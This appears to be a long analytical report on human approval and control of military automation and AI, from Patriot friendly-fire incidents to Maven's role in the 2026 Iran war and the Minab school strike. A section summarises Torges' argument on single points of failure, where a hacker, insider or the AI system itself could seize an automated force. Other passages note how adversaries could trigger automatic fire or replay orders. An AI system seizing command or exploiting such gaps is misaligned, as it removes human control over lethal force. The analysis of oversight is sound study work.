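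According to a 2003 Army briefing, 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened Patriot officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). By 2017 Hawley had concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its mode. He also doubted that any training would make people reliable monitors. Experiments on supervision can test that claim more directly than two accidents can.

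Hawley had predicted trouble in 1992, so he had a reason to conclude that his warnings had been right. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reached similar conclusions. It called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because the crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, and none of these caused any damage. It attributed the losses partly to the number of friendly aircraft in the air. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, or more than 4,000 for each hostile missile. With millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, even a very low error rate could produce a disaster. The protocol was "largely automatic", which would have suited a heavy missile attack but not such a crowded sky.

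The two losses amount to about one in every 20,000 friendly flights, but to 18% of the targets that US Patriot units engaged (2 of 11). An operator looking at a hostile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are wrong, which the first figure does not show.

The Army later changed the software, gave battalions a new coordination centre to oversee engagements, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Yet during a 2006 test of the new software, similar friendly-fire incidents were "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. He would still keep automatic mode, because operators who insist on controlling each shot may let some missiles through when many ballistic missiles arrive at once.

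### Limits of area, time and target

Designers and commanders can also restrict what a machine may do at a given level. For the convoy, the brigade might let the program redirect only trucks without passengers, only onto roads that engineers have surveyed, and only before 05:00. The limit on roads restricts who could be harmed by a mistake, and the time limit restricts how much the situation can change after the commander approves the arrangement.

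Such limits become more important as orders become less detailed. In a 2017 article, the U.S. Army distinguishes command by directive, in which a person controls every step, from command by plan, in which the machine finds its way between points set by a person. In command by intent, the machine receives only an objective, such as securing an area, and works out how to achieve it. Such an order also needs to specify what the machine may not do, because the objective alone does not.

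Limits on target type are the least dependable because they rely on the machine to recognise the type correctly. Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* reports that US rules let air defenders respond quickly to ballistic missiles but treat slower aircraft and cruise missiles differently. This makes sense because friendly aircraft seldom fly like ballistic missiles. But the Tornado's crew died under a rule that allowed fire only against anti-radiation missiles, because the system had classified their aircraft as one. Limits on time are easier to check, and so are limits on location, unless the enemy is jamming navigation signals, as both sides do in Ukraine.

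Time limits can also protect against machine faults. In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud after running for more than 100 hours. The US General Accounting Office found that a software error had made the system's tracking less accurate the longer it ran (reproduced in The Register, 2004). A rule requiring regular restarts would have limited the error, even if nobody had yet found its cause.

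### Veto windows and lost communications

A veto window is the time between a machine announcing an action and taking it. The window can be too short if several proposals arrive together. Suppose the brigade's program allows five minutes, eight proposals arrive at once, and each takes 40 seconds to read. The major can review seven of them, and the eighth takes effect unread. The program could avoid this by starting the clock only when the major opens a proposal, or by treating unread proposals as refused. Neither remedy works against an incoming missile, because it can hit before the major has read the proposal to intercept it.

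If the radio link fails, nobody at headquarters can veto anything. The designer then has to decide in advance what the machine will do.

| If the link fails, the machine | Driverless convoy | Air defence battery |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | The trucks halt, perhaps in view of enemy drones | The battery holds fire, and a missile may get through |
| Finishes the task already approved | The trucks follow their route, even if a patrol has since reported mines | It completes the current engagement and starts no other |
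| Continues within narrower limits | The trucks may turn back or take one alternative road | It fires only at ballistic missiles |
| Takes over the absent person's authority | The program chooses any route | It fires at whatever it classifies as hostile |

None of these is safe in every case. Stopping is a reasonable default for trucks on a quiet road but a poor one for a battery under attack. The Tornado case suggests that human crews need fallbacks as well as machines. The British inquiry describes the Patriot battery as "autonomous", meaning cut off from its battalion, not free of human control. The crew had lost much of its information but kept its authority to fire in self-defence. A better fallback would have reduced that authority as the information got worse, for example by requiring a longer wait before firing at anything other than a ballistic missile.

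### Whether the operator or the machine changes the level

In adjustable automation the operator changes the level, while in adaptive automation, as many researchers use the term, the machine does. Hawley and colleagues also call a system adaptive when the operator makes the choice. They cite a 1996 study in which changing the division of work during a task gave better results than a fixed division. Patriot's two modes are a limited form of adjustable automation.

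An operator who controls the level is more likely to know what it is. But a crew most needs help when it is busiest, and that is when it has the least attention to spare for changing settings. A machine can respond to overload by itself, as the British cockpit assistant did under rules that the pilot had agreed before take-off, but the crew may not notice the change. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case lost track of a mode that only people could change, and a system that also changes its own modes would give him more to keep track of.

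A program that takes over when the crew is overloaded can also switch too often. If it takes over whenever more than six proposals are waiting, it may switch back and forth as the number moves between six and seven. Engineers usually prevent this by setting two thresholds, so that the program might take over at eight and hand control back only when the number falls to three. It is harder to stop an enemy from causing the overload deliberately. If the system starts firing automatically when the crew has too many tracks to handle, an enemy can trigger this by sending cheap decoys.

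### Who may raise or lower it

These risks suggest different rules for raising and lowering a level. In the brigade, the duty captain could move the program from veto mode to approval mode, while only the major could move it the other way. The program might lower its own level when its data are old but never raise it.

Lowering a level can also create risks. After the F/A-18 loss, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, required its own authorisation for every engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the decision effectively put Patriot out of action. Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot was protecting, so the new rule was never tested.

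Air defence already has simple terms for such permissions. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a specific order. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an opinion article, proposes applying these statuses to autonomous weapons. The responsible commander would set the status and be accountable for the consequences, just as with human crews.

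The proposal makes clear who is accountable for the setting. It also assumes that a commander can predict what a machine will do under "weapons free" about as well as he or she can predict what a trained crew will do. In 2003, experienced officers misjudged Patriot, a system the Army had operated for almost 20 years.

### Consent given in advance

Some decisions will always be too fast for a person to make at the time. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders authorise such decisions beforehand in an "advance control directive". It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. A group with the necessary authority would consult experts and decide, without time pressure, what an autonomous system may do in specified future situations.

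The group would first have to learn how the system behaves, through training, exercises and simulation. A simulator can slow down a cyber defence that reacts faster than anyone can follow, so people can examine each decision. It can also speed up a surveillance vehicle that spends weeks crossing an ocean, because nobody stays attentive that long. For a swarm, people might study the results of many simulated missions before setting its limits.

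Devitt aims to preserve responsibility. On the account she uses, people are responsible for a decision if they make it freely, are capable of making it, and can reasonably foresee the consequences. Planning in advance makes them more likely to foresee those consequences. She offers a method for developing advance directives but does not list what they should permit.

The medical comparison has limits. A patient consents to treatment of his or her own body, while a military directive mostly affects people who have not consented to it. An enemy who learns the conditions for automatic fire can also avoid or trigger them, whereas an illness cannot adapt to a patient's directive. Foresight can fail even without an enemy. The people who wrote Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles had time to deliberate, and still did not exclude a friendly aircraft whose IFF set had failed. A directive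 would therefore need an expiry date and a list of events that cancel it.

### Signed orders and useful logs

A system that accepts changes of level must verify who is giving the order. Suppose a major raises the program's level for two hours. The major's terminal adds a digital signature calculated from the text of the order and a secret key. The program checks the signature with a matching public key and rejects the order if anyone has altered it. A serial number and a time stamp let the program reject a copy that an enemy has recorded and sent again later. The program must also check that a major may give this particular order, because a valid signature does not establish that authority. These checks cannot show whether the major understood the order or was coerced into giving it.

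Investigators later need to know which level was in force, who had set it, what the screen displayed, what data and software version the machine used, and when people responded. The Defense Science Board found that the records from 2003 often lacked the detail needed to determine exact causes. Handwritten logs are a poor substitute. Designers sometimes require operators to keep them to stay alert, but Hawley and colleagues observe that people can write entries without thinking about what they mean.

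Devitt suggests that an autonomous system's logbook could condense long uneventful periods and highlight changes and ambiguity. The Bluebottle, an uncrewed boat used for surveillance at sea, already works this way. Such a summary helps a supervisor but omits some evidence, so investigators would also need the complete record.

### A single point of failure

A signature protects against forged orders, but not against a harmful order from the authorised person or from an intruder who has stolen that person's key. Such an order could do far more damage if every recipient were a machine. Torges (2026) develops this argument in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought.

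In a human force, officers break down an order such as "Take and hold this island" into smaller orders for their subordinates, who generally obey but can also question an order, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful, so a corrupt order from the top does not automatically reach every unit. Torges fears that armed forces will lose this protection as they replace people with software that always obeys. In one emerging arrangement, one crewed aircraft directs several drones in place of human wingmen who might have hesitated. A lead drone could later direct the others, and further layers of software could direct the lead drones, until only one person remained at the top.

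Whoever controlled the top would then control the force. That could be a foreign hacker, an insider staging a coup, or the AI system itself if it pursued aims its makers never intended. The danger grows well before the last officer leaves, because it depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over any given command system. If one system controls the whole force, the attacker has a 1% chance of taking all of it. If ten independent systems control a tenth each and the attacker needs six, the chance is about one in five billion. But if all ten run the same software with the same flaw, the chance could rise to nearly 1% again.

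Nuclear states have faced a similar problem, with overwhelming force in the hands of a few people. Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from their experience:

- Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders, thanks to authentication and well-protected communications.
- Containment means that no single system can reach too much of the force, and that the systems do not all share one vulnerability.
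- Soundness of command means that somebody or something checks the order itself, for example by requiring a second person's consent or by having subordinate systems refuse unlawful orders.

Torges may overestimate how well people protect against illegal orders. He writes that no single illegal order can cause catastrophe in today's armed forces, but soldiers have often joined coups and carried out massacres on command. Machines could also be better than people at refusing such orders, if designers gave them narrow, well-tested grounds for refusal. They would still refuse some lawful orders and accept some illegal ones, as an approving officer does, and an enemy could cause some wrongful refusals by making a lawful target look like a hospital.

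Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, since both stop others from taking control of the force. Soundness of command restricts the commanders themselves, and introducing it usually requires their agreement. A general may accept that hackers might seize the force but still object to a machine that can refuse a general's orders. A legislature could get round this by funding automated forces only if they include such a check, and it would have more leverage before the forces exist.

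## What human approval is worth

A headquarters that requires an officer to approve a machine's proposals expects the officer to stop most of the wrong ones and let the correct ones through. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people do this, but experiments with soldiers and officer cadets are much more recent.

An approving officer can fail in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to report. It lowers the share of wrong orders that the officer catches. Psychologists call it an error of commission if the major sends the convoy down the valley road because the program recommends it, despite a patrol report on the desk that mentions fresh digging. They call it an error of omission if the major never looks for the report because the program raises no alarm. Algorithm aversion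 is the habit of rejecting a machine's advice even when there is evidence that the machine is more reliable. It raises the share of correct orders that the officer wrongly overrides.

### Imperfect advice in the laboratory

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, gave 18 participants a targeting simulation. One kind of automation only organised the information, while three others helped with the decision. When the automation was right, people decided faster than they did by hand. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell. With the more reliable version, accuracy fell further when people had help with the decision than when they had only organised information. With the less reliable version, accuracy fell in both cases. The difference is likely because people still have to read organised information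 to reach a decision, but may stop reading once they have a recommendation.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found a similar pattern. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it also left people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once a system moved from analysing information to selecting actions, as the brigade's program does when it recommends a route instead of only displaying the risk of each.

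Professional experience does not remove the problem. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) tested controllers who had to detect aircraft on conflicting paths. Reliable automation helped them find conflicts better and sooner than they could by hand, but their performance dropped significantly when the automation was imperfect. Missed conflicts seemed to do more harm than false alarms, which give the controller something to check, but this trend was only marginal.

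All these systems are older than today's language models. They produced alerts, lists or short recommendations, so the experiments cannot show how an officer would handle a page of fluent reasoning with references.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. After each answer, most participants received advice and could change their minds. They were told that the adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that it had either finished extensive testing or was still in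 testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

The curve shows how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them, because it includes people who switched to a correct answer. The participants had good reason to want advice, since they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and tossing a coin would have given an average of 2.5.

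For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, wrong AI advice misled the civilians in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, they estimated rates of 18.2% for the civilians and 8.3% for the cadets.

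This is encouraging, but as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that West Point's training made the difference. The academy selects its students, and the cadets took the survey three years after the civilians, when many more people had used AI. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the civilians' 52%. Adjusting for practice scores should correct for some of this difference, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The result for the cadets is also based on only 20 errors.

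The other main finding is that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion far more common than bias, but the figures may not support this. Kahn and colleagues say the analysis covers only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of rounds, so they would have received advice only about 520 times in all, whether or not it contradicted them. The percentages for cadets are based on 516 trials, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was already right and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

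The experiment also probably makes people look better than they would in approval mode. The cadets gave their own answers before they received the machine's advice, whereas an approving officer usually sees the machine's proposal first. And the advice was right only half the time over ten rounds, so the cadets had no chance to get used to a machine that is nearly always right.

### Soldiers who trust the machine less

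*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments that used a close replica of a real decision support system for targeting. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, particularly if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed this difference.

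Shereshevsky (2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*) argues that legal scholars have too readily assumed that officers will approve a machine's targets without scrutiny. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The result is important because the participants were military personnel making the kind of decision critics worry about most.

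However, people can approve fewer recommendations without being better at finding mistakes. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 strikes and 100 of them are wrong. Officers who distrust the machine and refuse 30% of its recommendations regardless of quality will stop 30 wrong strikes and 270 correct ones, and 70 wrong strikes will go ahead. Officers who refuse only 10%, all of them wrong, will stop all 100 wrong strikes. To tell these groups apart, researchers have to include recommendations known to be wrong and count how many of them participants refuse. Study participants also do not face a wartime queue of targets, so the result is limited evidence about the disputed reports of very short reviews in Gaza.

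Operators can also cause deaths by distrusting a system that is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

In some situations people may hardly use the machine's output. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes Australian experiments from 2024 in which participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. Some used software that labels the people, vehicles and buildings on a screen. In fairly simple scenes, the labels made no significant difference, apparently because people trusted their own eyes. The Australian Army Research Centre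 cautions against concluding that such tools will have no effect in real operations. The major choosing a route at 22:00 cannot see the valley road and has to rely on reports, which makes the program's output much harder to ignore.

### The DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force held three trials in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams built planning tools, and the Air Force compared their output with that of military staff. The Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times faster in the first trial without adding mistakes. It released more detail about the other two trials.

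| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match aircraft and weapons to targets | Plan responses to problems in the air, at sea, in space and in the electromagnetic spectrum |
| Human staff | 3 courses of action in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes, with 48% of options valid |
| Software | 10 courses of action in about 8 seconds | Under a minute, with 97% of options valid for the best tool |

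The figures for DASH 2, which imply that the software was about 400 times faster per plan than people, come from Robert Claude, a general quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He added that not all of the software's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as on par with that of people. Both accounts can be true, since the human plans may have had as many faults. In one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and the developers, who had only two weeks to build the tools, believed that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%.

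The DASH 3 figures are more striking because the best tool made far fewer errors than the staff. They come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, and compare the best of several tools with typical human performance. Henley gives no results for the weaker tools and does not explain how the judges decided whether a plan was valid.

The conditions also favoured the machine, as John Ohlund, the colonel in charge, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the staff problems outside their normal training and put them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software both received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the people often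 forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best tool had converted all the documents and spreadsheets into a form its software could use, and in a real crisis somebody would have to do this while the data kept changing. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and producing courses of action is only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning.

Even so, the trials weaken the assumption that a human check improves a plan. Claude wants a person in the loop to ensure plans are viable, but under the conditions of DASH 3, people's own plans were valid less than half the time. Recognising a bad plan may be easier than writing a good one, but it still requires knowing, for instance, which sensors work in cloud. If a tool is wrong in 3% of cases and reviewers spoil 2% of its correct plans, they have to catch about 65% of its errors just to offset the ones they introduce.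 The Air Force did compare human-only teams with human-machine teams in DASH 2, but its published figures mostly cover what the software produced and don't include the share of bad plans that reviewers caught.

### How long each proposal gets

A reviewer needs time to catch anything, and a staff can calculate how much there will be:

time per item = reviewers × working time ÷ items

Suppose two officers work a four-hour shift and the brigade's program produces 96 proposals. Each proposal gets 2 × 240 ÷ 96 = 5 minutes of an officer's time. If an update lets the program produce 960, that falls to 30 seconds, or to 15 seconds if the officers also spend half the shift on the radio. An officer must still approve every order, but can't open a road survey, check its date and call the engineers in 15 seconds.

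The result is an average, so it overstates the time officers have for each proposal when proposals arrive in bursts. It is most useful when compared with the time a proper check takes. If testers find that a competent officer needs six minutes to check a route, two officers can check 80 routes in four hours. A commander who wants more than 80 needs more officers or must accept that some routes will go unchecked.

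In DASH 2, two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One person reviewing 6,000 solutions in that hour would have 0.6 seconds for each, and ten people dividing the work would have six seconds. No headquarters would try this, so the software would have to rank about 300 solutions per problem and show the staff a few. The staff would then be approving a selection they had no time to check.

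### Habit, workload and lost skill

Even reviewers with enough time may become less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, because each shift without a mistake makes the next check feel less necessary. If 1% of the 96 proposals in a shift are wrong, an officer who checks them all thoroughly will find about one mistake per shift. If 0.1% are wrong, the officer may go ten shifts without finding any.

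A careless officer with an accurate program can be safer than a careful officer with a poor one. In the earlier example, the careful officer let through 20 of the program's 50 wrong orders. If the program gets only 10 wrong and an officer who approves out of habit catches 20% of them, 8 get through. The officer's approval stops only 2 wrong orders, and the commander should not count on it if the enemy finds a way to make the program fail more often.

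Workload makes checking harder. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. This may be sensible, because someone who can see less of the aircraft has more reason to accept help. But it also means that people rely on the AI more when they are less able to tell whether it is right.

Supporters of decision-support software expect it to relieve this pressure. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes an ideal in which software handles the technical detail and leaves people more time for larger questions, such as whether an attack is lawful. But the answers often depend on details. Whether the convoy's route is an acceptable risk, for example, depends on one patrol's remark about a culvert, and an officer who leaves the patrol messages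 to software is unlikely to see it.

Over months, officers may also lose the skill that makes their approval worth having. Planning 50 routes by hand teaches a captain that a road with good tree cover may still be a trap if trucks cannot turn round on it. A captain who has only approved routes may never learn this, and will be of little help if the program breaks down. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss a related worry, "moral deskilling", in which people who leave moral choices to a machine get worse at making them.

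None of the military experiments lasted long enough to test for lost skill. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and DASH 2 lasted two weeks. Staffs could measure any loss of skill themselves by planning one convoy in ten without the program and having experienced officers grade the results every few months. This would also give junior officers practice, but it would take up some of the time the program was supposed to save.

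Staff can come to trust software much faster than they lose their own skills. Ashley Nguyen, a lieutenant who took part in DASH 3, began as a sceptic but came to regard some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the staff a good starting point. This is one officer's impression in an official article, but treating a plan as a draft to be improved is reasonable. It becomes dangerous if the staff get used to plans that need little correction and stop looking for what is missing.

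### Choices the commander never sees

An officer can check every proposal carefully and still choose badly if the best option is not among them. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this problem, in which the alternatives never reach the commander, from automation bias, in which the commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends.

For the convoy, suppose the program removes the farm track because nobody has recorded that engineers strengthened the bridge. The major compares the main road with the valley road, asks sensible questions about both, and picks the better one. A psychologist watching would see no bias. Reviewing the two remaining routes for another hour would not help, because the program has already wrongly excluded the farm track.

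In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) are concerned with subtle influence of this kind on decisions about whether to go to war. They consider it harder to trace than a machine's outright recommendation to attack. Most experiments also have trouble tracing it, because they give participants a fixed set of answers and count how often people accept bad advice. They cannot detect the harm done when people never see an option.

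War on the Rocks blames institutions more than software. If commanders reward speed and apparent certainty, their staffs will let the program narrow the choice. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about standing procedures. If an order requires soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, whoever wrote the order is at fault for their mistakes, and training individuals to resist automation bias will not prevent those mistakes. For example, drills had taught the Patriot crews of 2003 to trust the system.

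### Explanations and confidence scores

In the Israeli experiments, explanations mainly reduced distrust, although designers often propose them as a remedy for blind trust. Participants treated the software's information less favourably than an intelligence officer's, but not when they received more detail. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* also describes their evaluations as more thoughtful. Greater trust is a benefit if the software's targets are as good as the officer's, but an explanation that makes people more willing to approve a wrong target does harm. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Romeo and Conti (2025) in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who knew little about AI.

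An explanation is more useful if it gives the reviewer something to check. "The valley road has the lowest risk score" only restates the recommendation. If the explanation is "No mine reports since 18:00; two patrol messages discarded as duplicates", the major can check whether those messages were duplicates.

A confidence score could direct attention to doubtful proposals. The two officers, who have eight hours of working time between them for 96 proposals, could spend 20 minutes on each of the 16 with the lowest scores and two minutes on each of the other 80. This works only if most of the errors are among the 16. A program that has wrongly discarded a report about mines will probably give the road a high score, so the officers would spend only two minutes on the proposal that most needs checking.

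People do respond to such signals. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had finished extensive testing as when told that it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded reasonably to what they were told, but the researchers randomly chose both the description and whether the advice would be right, so the two had no connection. Officers would probably respond the same way to a supplier's inflated score, so testers should check a score against the program's actual errors before a unit relies on it.

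### Second looks and planted errors

A reviewer can also decide before seeing the machine's answer. The cadets did this, which may be one reason so few of them followed wrong advice. Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. But an officer who plans the route first has done the work the program was meant to save. A brigade might reserve this method for decisions where a mistake could kill people and there is time to think.

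If two officers each independently catch 60% of the program's errors, only 16% get past both. However, if both have to read everything, each has half as long per proposal, and each may also refuse correct orders. The table adds a second officer to the earlier invented case, in which 50 of every 1,000 orders are wrong and an officer spoils 2% of the correct ones. Either officer can stop an order.

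| Reviewers | Wrong orders that get through | Correct orders spoiled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| One officer who catches 60% | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Two officers who each catch 60% | 8 | 38 | 46 |
| Two hurried officers who each catch 40% | 18 | 38 | 56 |

The second officer is worth having if a wrong order does much more harm than a spoiled one, as it does on a mined road. If halving the time means each officer catches only 40% of wrong orders, the pair let through almost as many wrong orders as one unhurried officer and spoil twice as many correct ones. The calculation also assumes that the officers make independent mistakes. Two people reading the same screen will both miss a message that the program has removed, so the second officer would do better to start from the patrol reports.

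Training may also help. Testers plant errors to measure an officer's catch rate, and an instructor can use the missed ones as lessons afterwards. Officers then see failures that they might not otherwise meet for months. None of the military experiments described here tested this, so its effect on officers in war is uncertain. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from education about AI, but the cadets' courses differed from the civilians' in many other ways.

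Planted errors measure performance only roughly. If an officer finds 12 out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Planting errors also changes how carefully officers read. An officer who knows that five proposals in every hundred contain planted errors has a reason to read all hundred, and may read less carefully once the planting stops. A unit could keep planting errors during operations, provided the system blocks every planted order even if an officer approves it. The planted errors should include omissions, such as a route missing from the list or a patrol report missing from the summary, because an officer who has practised only on visible mistakes will look only for those.

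## What is known of use in war

Nobody has published how many wrong proposals officers catch in a real war. Outsiders have to rely on statements by officials, claims by companies that sell the software, and leaks from usually anonymous sources. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) review public reports on the United States, Ukraine, Russia and Israel. They warn that it is difficult to identify a system's precise role in a particular use of force without privileged access.

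### Maven before the Iran war

The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find possible targets in drone video from the Middle East. Human analysts had been watching the footage, and by 2019 there were more than 4 million hours of it. Later versions added satellite images, infrared sensors and location data, and showed everything on one map, with yellow boxes around potential targets and blue boxes around places that forces must not strike. Palantir builds the current version, the Maven Smart System.

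According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, US forces used Maven to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, after a year of digital exercises. An official at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that people double-checked Maven's suggestions and that Maven did not make the decisions to strike.

Accounts of Maven's accuracy differ. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which helps manage Maven, claimed in 2024 that the agency's models matched or beat people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites 2024 data in which Maven recognized objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The two claims may concern different models or different objects, but a staff deciding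 how closely to check Maven's detections would need to know which one applied.

### Maven in the Iran war

The United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes Maven's part in the work:

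- It collected radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications, and combined them into one picture of the battlefield.
- It listed possible targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and ranked them by importance.
- It identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target, and drafted courses of action that included the munitions to use.
- After a strike, it could review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

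Commanders using Maven chose a target and a strike package by clicking on a screen. On the ten-level scale, this puts the system at level 4 for selecting an action, or level 5 if the click also sends the order. Much of this description comes from a talk at a Palantir conference by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He explained what the software can do, but not how often staffs rejected its suggestions.

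The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is less clear. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude worked inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The practical difference may be small if those points then appear on a ranked list. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported plans to replace Anthropic's models in classified work.

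Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools". He also said that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot, what not to shoot and when, as Arab News reports. The Pentagon later said, in a statement carried by NDTV, that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement followed the disclosure of a revised targeting doctrine that anticipates more automation.

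No public evidence contradicts these statements, and they fit what Klare describes. But they establish only who gave the order, not how closely anyone examined the target first.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate does not show how long reviewers spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and the staff had prepared much of the list beforehand. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* reports that officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds of new locations in the weeks before the attack. Preparing targets long in advance gives reviewers more time, but the intelligence may be out of date by the time of the strike.

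### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Casualty figures differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to KEYT, while Newswav's headline figure of 175 came from Iran's ambassador to the United Nations. NDTV estimated that 120 children died. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission later counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

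The US government has not disclosed whether AI was involved. In March it opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). KEYT reports that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. The Pentagon had not published them by early November, according to *The Pentagon Under the ‘Most Transparent’ Administration Is Sitting on Its Report* (2026) in the opinion newsletter The UnPopulist.

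Most of the detail therefore comes from anonymous officials. The fullest account is an investigation by Bloomberg, which many other outlets have summarised. Their agreement does not make the account more reliable, since they all draw on the same report. It describes a chain of failures:

1. The site had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.
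2. Satellite images showed new walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed some of the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026).
3. Maven included the site among the targets it recommended for the first day.
4. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, as Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports.
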